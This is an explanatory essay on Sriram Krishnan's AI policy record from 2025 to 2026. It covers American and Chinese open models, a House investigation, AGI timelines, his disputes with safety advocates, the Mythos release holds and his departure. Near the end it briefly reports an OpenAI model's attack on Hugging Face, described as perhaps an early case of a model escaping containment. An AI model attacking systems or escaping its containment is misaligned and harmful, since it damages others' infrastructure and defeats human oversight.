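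The shortage of large American open models looks mainly like a matter of business incentives, so it isn't obvious that deregulation would help much. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which helped it spread further than Moonshot could have spread it alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of paying customers, and by releasing their models they would be giving away what they sell. Nvidia has a better reason to release models, since people who use them need chips. Congress has begun to consider more direct help. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

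### How much people use Chinese models

Krishnan had suggested counting tokens to measure market share, and the best public source for this is OpenRouter, a service where developers can use and pay for models from many companies. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says its study with OpenRouter found that Chinese open models rose from close to zero usage in late 2024 to as much as 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 percent over the year studied. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that by April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese.

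The growth is real, but the 30 percent is a share of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, and a16z is wrong to call it a share of "all AI usage". OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare models and care about price. The data leave out people using ChatGPT and companies buying directly from Anthropic. If OpenRouter handled a tenth of the world's tokens and everyone else bought directly from American companies, a Chinese share of 30 percent on OpenRouter would be only 3 percent of the total.

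OpenRouter also doesn't count people who download a model and run it themselves, which makes Chinese usage look smaller than it is. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, but one developer may download a model many times and never use it. The data show that Chinese models have become much more popular with developers who shop around, but can't be used to calculate the Chinese share of the world market.

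### The House investigation

The Republican chairs of two House committees revealed some of this hidden usage on 20 November 2026, when they published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen and called it "fast and cheap", ThePrint reported. Investigators found that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that one of them summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

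DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. The investigators also looked at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Graylin reports that the company had presented a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as its own coding model.

The chairs compare these models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is useful in one respect, since a company can rename and modify a model until its customers don't know where it came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months.

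The comparison is weaker in other respects. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that hosting models there greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Beijing also cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. It could deny American companies future versions, and the House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The committee also warns that ordinary tests may miss dangerous behavior in a Chinese model, which is a risk wherever the servers are.

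Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairs made twelve recommendations, including a national effort to build American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Sixteen months after the Action Plan called for leading American open models, the two chairs, both senior members of the president's party, found that the US still had none that could compete with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

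## AGI and warnings of catastrophe, from August 2025 to mid-2026

Krishnan's positions on exports and open models make most sense if AI is a product like cloud software, which improves steadily while companies and countries compete for customers. A government that expected AI to match skilled people at most mental work within a few years, a milestone usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), might have more urgent worries than market share. From August 2025 Krishnan argued publicly against expecting AGI that soon, and he was often dismissive of people who warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Then in spring 2026 Anthropic told the government about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the administration he worked for began to delay model releases.

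### GPT-5 and "imminent AGI"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but found GPT-5 only a modest improvement on o3, the company's existing reasoning model. Krishnan wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

He gave little explanation at the time, but he probably reasoned that GPT-5 had apparently broken the trend behind forecasts of imminent AGI, so those forecasts had failed. People had expected AGI soon because each generation of models had been much better than the last, and GPT-5, the new flagship of a leading company, didn't seem much better.

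Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks it could kill everyone, replied that GPT-5 was on trend and far better than the original GPT-4. He argued that the step looked small because OpenAI had released several models in between, including o1 and o3, whereas only GPT-3.5 had come between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to run cheaply rather than making it as large as possible, so he thought it was a poor test of what a larger model could do.

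Even if GPT-5 had been a real disappointment, it would have been weaker evidence against near-term AGI than Krishnan suggested. Suppose someone had put the chance of AGI within five years at 30 percent, and thought an unimpressive GPT-5 was 50 percent likely if AGI was that close and 80 percent likely if it wasn't. After the release, that person should lower the estimate to about 21 percent. To get down to 3 percent, they would have to think an unimpressive GPT-5 was only about 6 percent likely if AGI was near. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to find plausible ones for which a single product launch would prove that AGI was not near.

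Whether Krishnan's claim holds up also depends on what "imminent" means. Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year, since GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready. Over ten years the claim is much harder to defend. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the idea that bigger models lead to AGI, put AGI eight to fifteen years away. The longer period matters more for policy, because power plants, chip factories and treaties all take years.

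Progress did not plateau after GPT-5 either. About eight months later, Anthropic had a model, Mythos, whose hacking ability worried the administration itself. That doesn't prove AGI is near, since a model can be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at other work.

In September 2025 Krishnan called the contest with China "existential", a word he did not apply to the risks of AI itself. That same month he was measuring the contest by market share, and a country can lose a lot of market share without its existence being in danger. The word fits better if AI might give one side a decisive military advantage. But AI that powerful is close to what the people he disagreed with feared, and it could be dangerous no matter who built it.

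### Sacks, Anthropic and the October post

On 14 October Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that the company was frightening officials into passing rules that would burden its smaller competitors. He was responding to a speech published by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was "deeply afraid". Clark mainly proposed that AI companies tell many more people what worried them and listen to the response.

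Clark seems to have meant what he said in the speech. Zeff (2025), who was in the audience, thought it was genuine. He added in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the federal government. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

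Sacks also accused Anthropic of being "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to report on safety. But Sacks had praised that law a week earlier as a possible national model, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark replied that Anthropic wanted a federal standard with a threshold to protect startups. Sacks was still accusing the company of regulatory capture in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

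Krishnan joined in a few days after the accusation with a longer and more courteous post. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* called his thoughts "interesting". Mowshowitz disliked much of the post but considered it a far better way to disagree than Sacks's.

Much of the post was about the safety advocates themselves. Krishnan described a "doomer" lobby that had allied with the left and was now out of power. He said safety organizations had smart people doing good technical work, some of them his friends, but that they "lack epistemic humility on their biases". He asked how many of their employees put their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI catastrophe, below 10 percent. He also asked why organizations such as Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for most forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

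Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, agreed that parts of the field had become too attached to very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that safety groups had lobbied the Biden administration with some success. But he rejected the political explanation, saying the advocates he knew feared a catastrophe, not being out of office. Mowshowitz added that polls on AI show almost no partisan split.

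On funding, Mowshowitz answered that hardly anyone else wants to pay for such forecasts. Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 for a project by Arvind Narayanan, one of the skeptics Krishnan wanted safety groups to talk to. When Sacks made similar complaints, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks.

Krishnan's question about p(doom) is a weaker test than it sounds. People who consider a danger remote seldom take jobs working on it, so a safety group would be full of worried people whether or not they were right. A group that hired only people who put the risk at 5 percent would pass the test and still have good reason to demand strong precautions. Questions about background can also apply to government officials. Ó hÉigeartaigh joked that a handful of people from a few investment and technology firms held every key AI post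 in government and used them to lecture others about regulatory capture.

Krishnan used analogies to argue about the risk itself. He imagined someone in 1997 studying whether Google's search algorithm could help people make biological weapons, and deciding that search threatened mankind. Someone in the 1980s might have read Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, as a chart leading to doom. He said such people could have stopped a lot of progress and "ceded it to our adversaries".

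Overcautious officials can do this kind of harm. But Mowshowitz pointed out that almost nobody raised those alarms about search engines, while many people had worried about advanced AI long before it existed. The analogy also holds only if AI resembles earlier technologies, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was the real disagreement. Krishnan, like Narayanan, sees AI as a "normal technology" that people will adopt gradually and keep under control. Clark and most safety researchers expect systems more capable than humans, which might not stay under control.

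Krishnan also wrote that there were "multiple timelines possible with huge error bars". This is sensible, but it contradicts what he had said in August, because if the error bars are huge, nobody has proved that AGI is far away.

He eventually urged safety groups to talk to "people in the real world using, selling, adopting AI". They would probably learn something, since Zeff cites a study in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophes. But they wouldn't hear much support for light regulation. Polls that Mowshowitz discusses found large majorities in favor of making AI companies liable for a wide range of harms, including some where Mowshowitz thinks liability would go too far. Today's users also can't say much about models that don't exist yet. For example, a shop owner who uses a chatbot to write advertisements has no special knowledge of whether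 next year's model could break into a bank's computers.

### State laws and European "doomerism"

Krishnan helped write the order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. He attended the signing and said afterwards that the order would protect companies from "onerous state laws", according to the Revolving Door Project. Fortune (2026) quotes the order's central argument, that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" for the US to dominate.

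He told *Law, disrupted* that a startup launching a model shouldn't have to hire lawyers to study fifty sets of rules, and that without a national law, big states such as California and New York end up setting policy for everyone. Many people who worry about AI would agree that a single good federal law is better than fifty state ones. But an executive order can only direct federal officials to challenge a state law in court. It can't cancel the law, and Congress has to pass any federal law that would replace it.

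Krishnan summarized the protections the administration wanted to keep as "four Cs": creators, communities near data centers, children and censorship. The list omits catastrophic risk, which SB 53 covers. If the federal government had removed laws like SB 53 on these terms, it would have left a gap in the area that Clark and others were worried about.

Krishnan took the same message to India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he said the European Union should be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism". He was criticizing the EU's AI Act, which deals mostly with ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and only in small part with catastrophic risks from the largest models. "Doomerism" is a poor description of the law, though his complaint about its effects was fair. While traveling in Europe that summer, he couldn't use Meta's Muse Spark model because,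 he said, Meta had found it too complicated to launch there.

### Mythos and the first holds

Within about two months of the India summit, Anthropic warned administration officials that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Krishnan told *Law, disrupted* that officials learned of it a week or two before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its effort to let selected organizations use the model for defense. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted by Hashim in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, said Anthropic had been using the model internally for about a month before the government knew.

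By Krishnan's account, the government felt "caught by surprise". Vance was confident that Microsoft and Apple could defend themselves, but kept asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana. Krishnan said the attacker could be a foreign government or a 17-year-old in Eastern Europe using hacking tools made by others.

The government made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI for early access to their models. Trump also signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models with officials before release. Krishnan remembered the signing as around mid-June. He said officials would see a model "maybe a few days" before attackers did, but Kasten described a 30-day review period and considered it a "reasonable compromise". Dean Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake".

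The system was voluntary, but the administration had also used stronger methods. In the weeks before July, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and had OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, both on national security grounds, according to *特朗普前AI顾问：总统反对严厉监管 不会设立专门审批机构* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. The holds were temporary, but they went further than the test-sharing rules in Biden's safety order, which Trump had revoked as too restrictive.

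### "There will not be an FDA for AI"

Krishnan defended this policy in a Financial Times interview published on 3 July 2026, days after he left. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* quotes him as saying, "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines before companies can sell them. Krishnan said Trump would never require companies to hire a team of lawyers before launching a model.

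The idea had come up inside the administration, and a remark by Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, prompted Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which argues that slow approval can itself kill people. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. Experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Sacks argued against delay on competitive grounds, telling Fox Business in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the US was only six to nine months ahead of China and "every month counts".

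Krishnan himself drew a comparison with nuclear power, saying regulators had not approved a single reactor for more than thirty years before Trump's second term. That is wrong, since they approved two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and both were running by 2024. But licensing a reactor is still very slow, and his broader point about bureaucracy doesn't depend on the mistake.

Krishnan told people who thought the administration had changed its mind that "two things can be true at the exact same time." He said the government could oppose red tape and still protect power stations, hospitals and banks from a dangerous model. He stressed that the reviews covered very few models and only a few abilities, mainly in hacking.

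He also said the Action Plan had recognized AI's risks all along, and its text supports him. The plan warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it directed the Commerce Department to test for this with developers. It also called for research into why models behave as they do and for screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could help prevent someone from building a dangerous virus. It did not propose holding back the release of any model, and it barely addressed AI systems escaping human control.

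The charge that Krishnan completely reversed himself is therefore too strong. He can fairly distinguish a model that already finds security flaws, which officials can test, from a future AGI whose behavior people have to predict. The Action Plan made roughly that distinction nine months before Mythos.

The administration did change course, though, on government review of models before release. Vance had said in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The American delegation there included nobody from the government's AI Safety Institute. By mid-2026 the government was examining models in advance and had stopped at least one release. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* urged Trump to "rethink his reversal".

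Distinguishing present from future risks is also less useful when models improve quickly. Mythos's hacking ability was a future risk when Krishnan wrote his October post and a present one about six months later. Officials who wait until they can test a dangerous ability may have only weeks to protect water plants that need years of work.

Krishnan did not really explain what would happen if a company refused to cooperate. When the interviewer asked whether the government could block a model, he called the question "theoretical and moot", saying that companies and officials had the same goals. The government had shown that it could a few weeks earlier, when it forced Mythos's withdrawal. Emergency holds are less predictable than a licensing system, which gives companies published criteria and a way to appeal. If officials can stop one company's model while a rival's goes on sale, they may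 be picking winners, which Krishnan said the administration would never do.

For the longer term, Krishnan liked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to set safety standards. He compared it to the film industry's rating system, which studios created to keep the government from judging their movies. He thought companies had the talent and computing power for the job, and he wanted the body to deal with biological as well as cyber risks. But the public would have more reason to want an outside check on AI standards than on film ratings, because a mistake about a model that can attack power grids could harm millions of people who never used it. Krishnan was suspicious of giving the role to an international body because he thought that would hand control of American AI to distant bureaucrats.

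He also said an OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face was perhaps one of the first cases of a model escaping containment, something "that people have long talked about". Many of those people worked at the safety organizations he had called biased. He used the incident to argue for American open models and did not say whether it had changed his view of those organizations' warnings.

### Departure

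Krishnan left the White House on 30 June 2026, after about eighteen months. Sacks, who had already stepped down as AI czar, said that Krishnan would continue as an "outside adviser". Krishnan was deliberately vague about his next job, but said he wanted to help the US and other countries prepare for what was coming, for example by building data centers and bringing manufacturing home. He thought the next eighteen months to two years would be critical. "We are riding this exponent," he said, and he expected models to improve at an increasing pace.
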